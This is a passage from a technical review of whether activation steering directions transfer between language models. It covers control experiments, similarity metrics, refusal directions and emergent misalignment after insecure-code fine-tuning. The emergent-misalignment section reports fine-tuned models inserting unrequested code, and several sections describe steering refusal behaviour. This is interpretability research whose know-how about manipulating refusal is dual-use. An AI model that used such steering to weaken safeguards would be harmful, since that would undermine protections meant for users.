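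The maps in this experiment were probably poor. Syed fitted them on 115 prompts at the final layer, where Armstrong and colleagues' maps had an R² of just 0.03 even with 600 prompts from nine domains. Syed's direction is the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompts. If Syed fitted the maps on data from only one version, coverage could also have been low, because the data would contain no examples of that difference. A poor map could explain why the carried directions were no better than random ones, but not why random directions had such large effects.

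## Would any push of the same size have done the same?

If Syed had tested only the carried directions, the experiment would have appeared to show six successful transfers. To show that a transfer is specific, researchers also have to run interventions that should fail, with different controls for different rival explanations.

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| A random direction of the same length, or one perpendicular to the native direction | Any push of this size changes the behaviour |
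| A random source direction sent through the map, or the real one sent through a shuffled or rotated map | Any vector that comes out of a map changes the behaviour |
| A direction computed after shuffling the labels | The choice of prompts produces the effect, not the difference between the two classes |
| A direction for an unrelated concept | Any meaningful direction changes the behaviour |
| A direction from the wrong layer | The effect doesn't depend on what the model represents at the chosen layer |
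| A vector from another example with the same answer | The vector only pushes towards an answer |

In the 110-pair study by Armstrong and colleagues, random directions had almost no effect on refusal, whether mapped or not. Other experiments have had less clear results.

### Equal length and equal disruption

In a space with d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d. With 5,120 activations per layer, that is 0.014. A random direction is therefore almost perpendicular to the native one, so the first two controls are nearly the same test. If one fails and the other passes, the difference is probably due to which vectors the experimenters happened to draw.

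A single random vector is therefore a weak control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers the events in a model's stories, reports that its one random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The real direction still had a much larger effect.

Two vectors of equal length can also disrupt a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. For a small push of length c along a unit vector v, this disruption is about

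½c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is 1 for one direction and 100 for another, pushes of equal length differ a hundredfold in disruption. To match them, the second push should be a tenth as long.

Luo and colleagues tested a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. None of 320 random directions that disrupted the model equally had as large an effect, but their average effect was 26.5% of that direction's. If effects were proportional to the push, the effects of random directions and their opposites would cancel out, and the average would be close to zero. Disruption by itself therefore seems to have made the model score as less agreeable.

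Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect. A carried direction could therefore recover most of the native effect even if the map preserved the native direction only roughly. This measurement comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the figure may be quite different elsewhere. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the real directions had an average effect of 0.124, compared with 0.001 for random directions of equal length. Controls matched for disruption also had effects close to zero.

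### Directions for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Syed's four models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. After fine-tuning on insecure code, they put unrequested code into 43 to 76 of their answers to 115 prompts, compared with 4 before.

A direction separated each fine-tuned model's activations from the original's with 99.6% accuracy (229 out of 230). For comparison, Syed fine-tuned Qwen on secure code, and the separation accuracy was at chance, 50%, with an effect size of exactly zero. An effect of exactly zero is surprising, since any fine-tuning should shift a model's activations at least slightly.

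Subtracting a model's own direction removed code in 21 to 51 answers. Syed called the effect specific if every control direction of the same length had less than half the effect. Qwen, Llama and Ministral passed, and their random and perpendicular directions changed at most two answers. Gemma was borderline because its random control passed with three seeds and failed with one.

The next table shows the six pairs in which a direction carried from another model substantially reduced the behaviour. All six failed at least one control.

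| Source → target | Answers with code, before | After | Random | Perpendicular | Wrong layer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma → Qwen | 70 | 27 | fail | pass | fail |
| Qwen → Llama | 79 | 33 | fail | fail | fail |
| Gemma → Llama | 79 | 56 | fail | fail | fail |
| Qwen → Ministral | 55 | 30 | fail | fail | pass |
| Gemma → Ministral | 55 | 35 | fail | fail | fail |
| Ministral → Llama | 82 | 69 | fail | fail | fail |

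A carried direction could work better than the random one and still fail this test, if it was less than about twice as good. But the random directions clearly had large effects. In Llama, a random direction as long as the native one changed at most two answers, while one as long as the direction carried from Qwen must have removed code from at least 23. The target model, layer and prompts were the same, so the difference is most likely due to the length of the push. Syed didn't rescale the carried directions to the native length, and some may have been much longer.

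Syed concludes that linear maps can carry influence between model families but not targeted control. The evidence supports this for the maps and directions tested. But those maps were probably poor, as the previous section explained, so the evidence doesn't show that a better linear map would also fail.

### Suppression and induction

All six of Syed's transfers suppressed a behaviour, which is weaker evidence than inducing one. Suppose that a push disrupts a share q of a model's answers, and that disrupted answers show the behaviour at some low rate b. If the original rate is p, the new rate is

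(1 − q)p + qb

Of Llama's 115 answers, 79 contain code, compared with 4 of the original model's 115. If disrupted answers contain code as rarely as the original model's, a push that disrupts half of the answers lowers Llama's count from 79 to about 42. The same push leaves the original model's count at 4. Disruption can therefore look like successful suppression, but it can't produce a behaviour that disrupted answers rarely show.

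The native directions in Syed's study also suppressed insecure code much better than they induced it. Adding them to the original models raised the count from 4 to 14 in Qwen and left it at 4 in the other three. The controls show that suppression depended on the direction, but because adding the direction had so little effect, it remains unclear whether it represents a tendency to write insecure code.

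The place where Syed intervened may explain both results. Syed changed the activations at the final layer, on the last token of the prompt. No later layer uses them, so the change can affect the answer only through its first token. If a fine-tuned model tends to open with code, a random push that changes that token might be enough to make it write ordinary prose again. The answer would still be fluent, so checking for gibberish wouldn't reveal the problem. Changing only the first token would rarely make the original model write code.

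Random directions also reduced unsafe images in some of the image generators described earlier, so this problem isn't limited to small language models. Researchers can guard against it by testing whether a direction can induce a behavior as well as suppress it, as Armstrong and colleagues did with refusal.

Induction is less informative when only two answers are possible, because any push that stops a model from outputting "true" will make it output "false". Induction is also less informative if the induced behaviour is one that a disrupted model produces anyway, such as a request for the user to rephrase.

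### Meaningful directions that are not the right one

Random directions are unlike most vectors a model produces, so outperforming them may be too easy a test. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with several meaningful alternatives of equal length. Each steering vector was an average of attention-head outputs over prompts containing worked examples of a task. The researchers added it to prompts in which they had mismatched the examples and their answers, then measured how far the model's preference moved towards the correct answer. A score of 1 equals the gain from replacing the last token's activations, at the layer where the vector was added and every later layer, with those from the correctly matched prompt.

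In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish scored 0.824, and no other direction scored above 0.085. In Qwen, the vector for putting verbs into the past tense scored 0.544, but three other meaningful directions scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665. Two of them came from activations on the same task, so their success isn't surprising, while the third was the vector for a different task. A random direction scored only 0.175, so with that control alone, the past-tense vector would have looked fairly specific.

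The length of these vectors may be part of the problem. They were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between the model's activations on the correct and mismatched prompts. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to that typical length, the scores fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama.

A vector can also pass the controls for direction and map because it makes a particular word more likely. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model on the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered "entailment", even when asked whether "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob". Yuan and Vlachos computed a vector from the model's successes and failures, and adding it made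 the model label every contradiction correctly.

They then carried the vector to a Qwen model through a linear map. Accuracy on the target task rose from 6.2% to 96.6%, while a random map left it at 6.2%. This looks like a specific transfer of the ability to detect contradictions.

Next, they added the vector to Llama on valid inferences that the model already handled well. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called 298 of the 500 valid inferences contradictions. On three other reasoning tests, simply raising the score of the word "contradiction" in the model's output had the same effect as the vector. Adding the vector only at the final answer restored full performance on contradictions, while adding it only during the reasoning before the answer did nothing. The two models therefore seem to share a direction for the word "contradiction", a real but much less interesting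 correspondence.

The most useful test here used questions on which better reasoning and a preference for one word would give different answers. Luo and colleagues took the same approach to testing a direction meant to stop models from agreeing with mistaken users. They asked each question twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score in all four comparisons when the user was wrong, but it also lowered the score in three of them when the user was right. Steering had apparently made the models more likely to disagree with users in general.

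### Shuffled labels and wrong layers

Much of the original direction can survive when researchers shuffle the labels before computing it, even though shuffling is meant to remove only the difference of interest. Suppose that the activations in each of 100 pairs of prompts differ by 3 along the first axis, and by either 1 or −1 along the second. With correct labels, the differences along the first axis add up to 300. Shuffling flips the sign of each pair's difference at random, so the sum is typically about 30 along the first axis and 10 along the second. The result is much shorter but still tends to point along the first axis, so rescaling it often gives something close to the original direction or its opposite.

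Luo and colleagues found this pattern in real activations. Of 320 shuffled directions, 25% had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the real one. The four shuffled directions that had a larger effect than the real one all had similarities above 0.8. Adding more pairs doesn't solve the problem, because all the sums shrink together relative to their original size. A failed shuffled-label control can therefore mean that the shuffling didn't remove the direction, so researchers should also report how similar the shuffled directions are to the real one.

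In Yuan and Vlachos's experiment, a vector computed from shuffled labels also made the model answer "contradiction" every time. Random and perpendicular vectors of the same length had no effect. The successes used to compute the vector were almost all entailments and the failures almost all contradictions, so the shuffled vector still pointed along the difference between the two answers.

The wrong-layer control is informative mainly when the layers are far apart. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a direction from a neighbouring layer may be nearly the same and work for the same reason. Yuan and Vlachos moved their intervention from layer 13 to layer 2 of a 16-layer model, where it raised accuracy by only 15 percentage points and changed thousands of other answers. This fits their view that the vector acts on the choice of the final word.

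### False maps

Controls can also replace the map. The Pythia experiment in the first section, from *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested several kinds of false candidate besides the rotated map. For one, the experimenters shuffled which activations belonged together before fitting the map. The table gives medians across four combinations of models and layers.

| Candidate | R² | CKA | Agreement between output changes |
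|---|---|---|---|
| The fitted map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| A map fitted on shuffled pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| The fitted map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| A map to an untrained target | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

CKA is the same in the first three rows because its formula doesn't include the map. Applying the map to the first model's activations before computing CKA wouldn't reveal the rotation either, because rotations don't change CKA.

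R² does detect the rotation. The rotated predictions vary about as much as before but are no longer related to the correct values. The squared error is therefore roughly the variance of the correct values plus that of the predictions, which makes R² close to −1. Shuffled pairs give an R² near 0 instead, because there is no relationship for the regression to fit and it predicts roughly the average.

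The acceptance test in the first section passed a candidate if either R² or CKA exceeded 0.5. All 12 of the false candidates it accepted had a high CKA, but only two had a high R², so most of the errors came from treating a high CKA as evidence for a particular map. Requiring a high R² on new data would have avoided nearly all of them.

For the intervention test, the experimenters took the difference between two activations in the first model and added it at a single token. They sent the same difference through the map, added the result to the second model, and correlated the changes in the two models' next-token predictions. A candidate passed if the median correlation was above 0.2. This test made no errors with the Pythia models. With pairs of protein models, the test based on R² and CKA accepted 12 of 15 false candidates. Adding the intervention test rejected all 12 and kept the genuine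 maps.

An earlier version of the intervention test was misleading because it replaced the activations at every token with a single average vector, which pushed both models towards the same common words. A control made from random tokens scored 0.70, higher than the genuine pair's 0.39. The experimenters fixed this by changing only one token and subtracting the average response across interventions before computing the correlation. Two models can respond alike to a large disturbance because both fall back on common words, so agreement between their outputs is evidence of a shared mechanism only if it depends on which change the experimenters made.

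### Another example with the same answer

A refusal direction is averaged over many prompts and should affect them all similarly. A vector taken from a single example may also carry something specific to that example. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer* by replacing the vector with one from a donor, a different example with the same correct answer.

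In Xie and colleagues' main task, models judged whether an action in a short story followed a moral norm. For each story, they took the difference between a source model's activations for two possible actions and carried it to a target model. They gave the current story's vector and the donor's vector the same length and pointed both towards the correct answer. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one.

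In one group of models, made up of a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model, the current vector gave a margin 1.913 higher than the donor's on 64 stories, with a 95% interval from 1.370 to 2.455. This multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 6.8. Accuracy was 93.5% with the current vector, 84.9% with the donor's and 85.9% with no intervention. The donor vectors didn't improve accuracy, so a general push towards the right answer can't explain the current vector's success.

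The other group contained two Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. In these models, a general direction, averaged over other stories with the same answer, raised the margin by 1.978. The current vector did no better than the donor's (difference −0.012, interval −0.450 to 0.402). Comparing steering only with no steering would have shown a strong effect, but no detectable part of it depended on the current story. Xie and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the results, so it is less reliable than the planned one for the first group.

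The contrast didn't appear in a second task, choosing the right ending for a story. In the Qwen-based group, the current vector beat the donor's by 0.226, but without improving accuracy. In the mixed group, the difference was 0.123, and the interval included zero. The results therefore don't show that transfer between families carries more specific information than transfer within a family.

It is also unclear what the specific information was. The maps have rank 2, so all the vectors carried from one model to another lie in a single plane. The current vector and the donor's also have the same length, so they can differ only in their angle within that plane. Getting the angle right clearly mattered in the mixed group, but an angle can't encode much of a story's content. Xie and colleagues used the correct answers to orient both vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that a source model could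 give a target model an answer it lacked.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used a similar control within individual models when testing whether an attention head carries the operation that a prompt asks for. Suppose one prompt asks for the time two hours after 3:00 and another asks for the time two hours before it. If we copy a head's activations from the first prompt to the second and "5:00" becomes more likely, the head may have carried addition, the answer "5:00", or only the general context of the prompt.

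Two controls help separate these possibilities. A same-answer control takes the activations from a prompt such as "two hours before 7:00", which also gives 5:00 but uses subtraction. A same-computation control takes them from another prompt that asks for the same operation as the target. If either control raises the probability of "5:00" as much as the original patch, the patch isn't evidence that the head carried addition.

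Removing five heads from a Qwen model damaged its answers about time. Probes could read task information from the selected heads, and restoring one head's activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it. Moving that head's activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But the same-computation control raised it by 1.338, so the head seems to have carried general context.

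In another Qwen head, changing a few directions raised the log-probability of the intended answer by 0.222. The same-answer control had a similar effect, and in the hardest cases the model's choice of answer never changed.

Quirke tested heads in three models this way, and none transferred an operation cleanly. The method may have missed some heads that can. As a check, Quirke added a vector known to represent a task to prompts that didn't specify one, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Moving addition into a subtraction prompt also requires overriding an explicit instruction, so a failure there doesn't prove that the head carries no operation.

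## How well does geometric agreement predict causal transfer?

A similarity score alone can't replace testing the intervention, because causal transfer also depends on the map used to carry the intervention between models. In the 110-pair study by Armstrong and colleagues, linear CKA between models was 0.84 halfway through the networks, but the effect of carried refusal directions ranged from almost nothing to the full native effect, depending on the prompts used to fit the map.

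Their coverage score helps researchers choose prompts, but not the pair of models. Several other studies have measured both geometry and the effects of interventions.

### Three levels of evidence in the same models

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit compared four models' representations, fitted maps between them, and injected mapped activations into a model while it generated text. Three of the models, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, process text from left to right, while the fourth, FLAN-T5-base, has an encoder that processes the whole text at once.

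Cárdenas Piepereit compared the models' representations of 24 pairs of related or synonymous words. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 among the three left-to-right models, and 0.01 to 0.11 between them and FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit also compared untrained, randomly initialized copies of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
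| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Neighbour overlap (mKNN) | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Measured by CKA, training removed nearly all of the similarity. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large activations in the trained models, but the small number of inputs probably matters too. With 48 words and around 800 activations per layer, the ordinary estimate of CKA averages about 800/848, or 0.94, for unrelated random data, so a score of 0.82 is not evidence of similarity. If a single activation dominates each trained network, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between two neurons. That averages 1/47, or about 0.02, when the neurons are unrelated, so networks with nothing in common could also produce the low score after training.

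Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to map one model's activations for a question to another model's. A mapped state counted as correct if it was closer to the target's real state for that question than to the target's states for any of 19 other questions. Between the left-to-right models, 45% to 50% of mapped states were correct, compared with 5% by chance. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, 5% were correct, no better than chance. Neighbour overlap was a poor predictor of this failure, because its range for that pair (0.18 to 0.30) overlaps the range for the pairs that worked (0.19 to 0.43).

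For the causal test, the target model received only the prompt "Answer:". The experiment replaced the model's activations at the last token, halfway through the network, with the mapped state for a question. The model then wrote up to 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the target's representation of this text was closer to the original question than to the other 19. The control injected the mapped state for a different question.

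| Source → target | Mapped states correct | Successful injections | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 → Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 → Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair showed a significant effect (p = 0.047 after correction for three tests), and the evidence for it is weak. The 23.3% is seven of 30 trials, which used ten questions with three random seeds each. The significance test treats the trials as independent, but the seven successes could come from as few as three questions. If the test counted each question once, three successes and no reversals would give p = 0.25.

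The outcome also reflects topic more than content. When the injected question was "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle, and a question about bicycle wheels led to text about animals' legs. This fits the comparison of representations, where related words were often close together but only Mistral reliably placed synonyms close together at every layer tested.

The maps scored almost equally well in all three pairs, so the score didn't identify the one pair in which injection worked. The study has no native comparison, in which Mistral receives its own state for the question, so we can't tell whether the two failures came from the maps into Mistral. Changing one token at that layer might be unable to convey a question to Mistral, however good the map. Another possible cause is that Mistral was a base model, while Phi-3 was a chat model. Compression alone is an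 unlikely explanation, because both models ran with weights stored in four bits.

### Replacing a model's activations

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tested whether a small model's activations could help a larger model answer multi-step questions. They scaled the activations to a standard length, then fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own, and R² was 0.88.

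Both models read the full question. Zhang and Xin then inserted the mapped activations two-thirds of the way through the larger model. The table shows how often its output contained the correct answer.

| Activations in the larger model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Its own, with no intervention | 8.8% |
| Its own, removed and reinserted | 8.8% |
| Its own, plus a small mapped vector | 9.3% |
| A blend of its own and the mapped ones | 4.9% |
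| Mapped, rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Mapped, not rescaled | 0.3% |
| Mapped from a different question | 0.5% |
| Random, of the usual length | 0.0% |

The mapped activations unsurprisingly failed to help. The larger model had already read the question, so even a perfect imitation of its own activations would have left accuracy at 8.8%. The smaller model may also have had no useful information to add. When it wrote text for the larger model to use in place of the original context, accuracy was 8.3%. The mapped vector was also at most about 1% as long as the larger model's own activations, so it could hardly have helped or hurt accuracy much.

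The damage from replacement is more informative. Reinserting the model's own activations did no harm, but replacing them with rescaled mapped ones reduced correct answers from 35 out of 396 to about three. Mapped activations from the right question did not do significantly better than those from a different question.

A map can fail in this way and still have a high cosine similarity. Suppose a model's activations are (10, 1) when the answer is yes and (10, −1) when it is no. A map that always produces (10, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with both, but its output no longer distinguishes yes from no. Zhang and Xin's R² rules out a map this crude, but the 12% of variation that their map didn't explain may include information the model needed.

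Replacing whole activations is also a harsher test than adding a direction. Armstrong and colleagues' general map had an R² of only 0.47 but still transferred 54% of the refusal effect. Their target models kept their own activations, so the map only had to get one direction roughly right. The two R² values come from different data, but they suggest that the fit a map needs depends heavily on the intervention.

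### Directions for reasoning behaviours

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) carried directions for six behaviours, such as checking a result or changing strategy, from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first is a Qwen-based model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, and the second is a Qwen chat model.

They first checked whether each carried direction was correlated with how often the target showed the behaviour on programming problems. For five of the six behaviours, the correlation was between −0.05 and 0.03. For the sixth, breaking a problem into parts, it was 0.16. That direction was also correlated with problem difficulty (0.13), so it may have tracked difficulty instead of the behaviour.

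Gjølbye and colleagues then steered the target model along four of the directions at nine strengths. Stronger steering didn't produce a steady change in accuracy, the length of the reasoning or the frequency of any behaviour. These results are consistent with the correlations, and they conclude that such directions don't work as controls in another model.

But the experiment doesn't show whether the map failed or the directions had no effect to begin with. Gjølbye and colleagues don't report steering the source model with these directions, or the target model with directions found in the target itself. They did test a direction for problem difficulty in the reasoning model it came from. A probe could read difficulty from that model's activations, but steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random or perpendicular directions. If the same is true of the behaviour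 directions, the map had no effect to transfer.

In *VERS* (2026), a direction for a reasoning behaviour did transfer between models. The direction had a clear effect in the source model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, where it reduced expressions of doubt and so shortened the reasoning by 30%. When fitted maps carried it into models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, it removed 88% to 92% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt and shortened the output by 30% to 35%. Random source directions sent through the same maps made the output longer.

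### Similar vectors within a single model

Within a single model, researchers can compare two steering vectors without a map. This removes one source of error and leaves the simpler question of whether vectors that point in similar directions have similar effects.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj computed vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four chat models. Raj then steered each model with the vector for one behaviour and measured the change in another. Testing 42 ordered pairs of behaviours at seven depths in each model gave 1,176 measurements. Raj scaled each vector to the same length relative to the model's typical activations at that depth.

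The rank correlation between the cosine similarity of two vectors and the change in behaviour was 0.290. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes, the correlation was 0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero. So cosine similarity gives some indication of whether steering one behaviour will raise or lower another, but it barely predicts the size of the change.

For example, suppose that vectors with cosine similarities of −0.5, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 change a behaviour by −1, −5, 5 and 1 percentage points, respectively. Because the signs always match, the rank correlation is positive (0.6), even though similarities further from zero go with smaller changes.

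Depth may partly explain the weak result on size. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% of the way through the models and 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths, so pooling the depths could hide a relationship within each one. But *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also found similar vectors that had no effect on behaviour when used for steering. The vectors were computed from different datasets in one Qwen model and had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, far above the 0.02 typical of random directions.

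Cosine similarity is a more successful predictor when it compares a steering vector with the individual differences between pairs of examples used to build it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that when the average similarity between these differences and the final vector was higher, steering had larger effects and pushed fewer examples the wrong way. This makes sense because if the differences point in many directions, probably no single vector represents the behaviour well.

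### Function vectors across prompt templates

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested another kind of transfer, within single models. A function vector is a model's average activations on prompts with worked examples of a task, minus its average activations on prompts without them. Adding this vector can make the model perform the task with no examples. Nadaf computed each vector with one wording of a task, such as "The opposite of X is", and used it with another, such as "antonym(X) =". The study covered 12 tasks, eight wordings of each and six models, which gave 4,032 ordered pairs of wordings.

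The task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model. Adding the cosine similarity between the two wordings' vectors raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points. A smaller earlier study had reported a correlation of −0.572 between similarity and transfer, but in Nadaf's larger set the correlation ranged from −0.20 to 0.13. The earlier figure came from combining one task on which the vectors worked with two on which they mostly failed.

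A vector's effectiveness with its original wording predicted transfer much better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. So most failed transfers happened because the vector was poor to begin with, not because the two wordings didn't match.

Nadaf also checked whether the correct answer was readable from the model's activations. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to activations from an earlier layer to get a list of likely next tokens. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the function vector worked, but the correct answer was among the lens's top ten tokens less than 10% of the time at every layer. For example, a vector for naming capital cities gave a Llama model 88% accuracy, while the lens found the answer at most 5.6% of the time. A more flexible probe could read the answer in five of the ten cases, but no decoder could read it in the other five.

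These counts probably overstate the gap. The decoders read activations from runs without the function vector, when the model may not have been doing the task and so had no answer to decode. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, while the decoders covered only the next token. Three of the five remaining cases involved naming an object's colour. Because few colours are common, probes trained on shuffled labels scored 88% to 99%, which left little room to detect real information.

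Nadaf suggests that a function vector works like an instruction that later layers carry out. This would explain why the vectors usually worked best in early layers while answers became readable only in late ones. It also means that a probe for the answer is a poor test of whether a vector will work. Even among successful vectors, the answer was not always readable after steering. The lens could read an object's colour in 92% of cases in a Mistral chat model, up from 1%, but it still found capital cities less than 8% of the time in the Llama model.

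### The shared part of output geometry

The studies so far give little support to geometry as a predictor. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, reports a more positive result by comparing the geometry of models' outputs instead of their activations. For each pair of prompts i and j, the distance between a model's next-token predictions is

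d(i, j) = 2 arccos Σₐ √( pᵢ(a) · pⱼ(a) )

where pᵢ(a) is the probability of token a after prompt i. The distance is 0 if the two predictions are identical and π if they have no token in common. Picozzi correlated the ranks of these distances between models, as in RSA. Across ten models, including some that aren't transformers, the average correlation was 0.88 for outputs and 0.62 for activations in the middle layers. One reason for the difference is that, as in the linear networks described earlier, the geometry of the activations can change without affecting the outputs.

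Picozzi then separated this geometry into a shared part, averaged over the models, and a residual for each model. A probe trained to identify a prompt's topic from eight options was 72% accurate in the model it came from and 66% accurate in other models. It was 70% accurate when it used only the shared part, and below the 12.5% expected by chance when it used only the residual.

This probe transfers because of the geometry that the models share. This follows partly from the definitions, because the residual is whatever a model doesn't have in common with the others. The more substantial finding is that the shared part contains nearly all the topic information the probe could use. But the test only read information from the models and didn't intervene on them. The probe also worked from distances between the models' outputs, so its success is weak evidence that a direction in one model's activations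 will steer another.

### What each measure predicts

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap and cosine similarity, the Fisher matrix that Luo and colleagues used to match control directions takes later layers into account. It can therefore predict the size of a small push's effect accurately. Picozzi calculates it as

G = JᵀHJ

Here J measures how the final layer's activations respond to a change at the chosen layer, and H measures how sensitive the predictions are to the final layer. In 99 tests on 11 models, Picozzi found that the median ratio of the actual change in output to the predicted change was 1.000.

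The two cow classifiers show why this works better. Suppose each gives a probability of "cow" that rises smoothly with the variable it uses. Their representations are identical, so CKA is 1. But G differs between the networks. For small changes to (a, b), its only nonzero entry is the one for a in network A and the one for b in network B.

G predicts how much the output will change, but not whether the model will start refusing requests or change the subject. Picozzi also computed G separately within each model. A useful next experiment would map directions from a source model to a target model, check whether G identifies the same directions as important in both, and then test whether that agreement predicts recovery.

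*RAST* (2025) offers some support for comparing effects in this way. It measures how training for reasoning changes the next-token scores of models of different sizes. More of the training's benefit carried over from one model to another when their scores changed in more similar ways. The paper compares only a few pairs of models, but the result suggests that similar responses to a change are a better sign of transfer than similar arrangements of inputs.

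| Measure | What it helps predict | What it doesn't predict well |
|---|---|---|
| CKA or neighbour overlap between models | Whether the models group inputs in similar ways | Whether an intervention will transfer |
| How well a map matches activations | Whether the map preserves differences such as topic | Whether the target can use the mapped activations |
| Coverage score | Which prompts to use for fitting a map | Which pair of models will do best with that map |
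| Cosine similarity between two steering vectors | To a limited extent, whether one will raise or lower the other's behaviour | The size of the change |
| Agreement among the differences that make up a vector | Whether the vector steers reliably in its own model | Transfer to other models, which remains untested |
| Output sensitivity, G | How much a small push will change the output | Which behaviour will change |

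## Does successful transfer show that two models work the same way?

The result of a transfer experiment still needs interpreting. Armstrong and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from theirs: the transfer of a refusal direction "shows that the mechanism corresponds across models". The argument behind this runs roughly as follows:

1. The direction influences the behaviour in the source.
2. The map turns it into a direction that stands for the same property in the target.
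3. The carried direction changes the target's behaviour as predicted, and control directions don't.
4. Therefore, the two models produce the behaviour by the same mechanism.

Random directions and similar controls test whether the effect in the target model is specific to the transferred direction. They don't test whether the source model uses that direction or whether the map between the models preserves its meaning. Even if both were true, it would still be an open question whether the two models work the same way.

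### A source that rarely refuses

Transfer can succeed even when the direction has little effect in the source model. Mistral-7B served only as a source in the 110-pair study. It rarely declines harmful prompts, and adding its own refusal direction makes it decline at most 20% of harmless ones.

When the map's data included 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, 97% of the 500 runs recovered at least 80% of the native effect. Mistral was the source in 50 runs, and even if all the weak runs were among them, about two-thirds of the 50 must have reached 80%. So a direction that barely affects Mistral worked well in other models. Mistral evidently represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but because it hardly ever declines requests, this success can't show that it declines them in the same way as the targets.

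### Two variables that change together

The cow classifiers show that the same direction can work in two networks that compute their answers differently. Network A answers from the cow variable, a, and network B from the pasture variable, b. The two variables always match in the original data. Adding the difference of averages, (2, 2), switches both networks to "cow". Subtracting it from (1, 1) gives (−1, −1), which switches both back to "no cow", so the direction passes tests of both induction and suppression.

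Testing random directions as a control wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose each network also has 4,094 unused activations. A random direction as long as (2, 2) would typically change b by only about 0.04, far too little to affect B's answer, so the carried direction would look specific.

A finer intervention, such as subtracting (2, 0), changes A's answer and not B's. But a fitted map can hide even this difference. Suppose that we fit a ridge regression from A to B on the original photographs, half of them at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1). With a very small penalty, the map is approximately

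W = [ ½ ½ ; ½ ½ ]

because the data contain no information about how a and b vary separately. This map turns (2, 0) into (1, 1). If we restore the original length of 2, the carried direction is about (1.41, 1.41), and subtracting it from (1, 1) gives (−0.41, −0.41). B now answers "no cow". We changed only the cow variable in A, and the map turned it into a mixture of cow and pasture.

If the fitting data also contain cows on beaches and pastures without cows, in equal numbers, W is close to the identity matrix. It then leaves the direction (2, 0) almost unchanged, and B's answer stays the same, as it should. A successful transfer is evidence only about the interventions researchers tried, so to expose the difference they need examples that separate the variables both when they choose the intervention and when they fit the map.

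Refusal directions may also mix two signals, because a harmful prompt differs from a harmless one both in its content and in the answer the model is about to give. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced what refusal vectors contribute through attention heads and converted those contributions into words. The highest-scoring words related to both harm and refusal. If one model's later layers responded mainly to harm and another's mainly to the upcoming refusal, a direction that combined the two could still transfer perfectly. Testing harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful ones that it answers would help separate harm from refusal.

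### Matching the averages

A second objection is that a map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts may reproduce the target model's own refusal direction, regardless of how the source model uses its activations.

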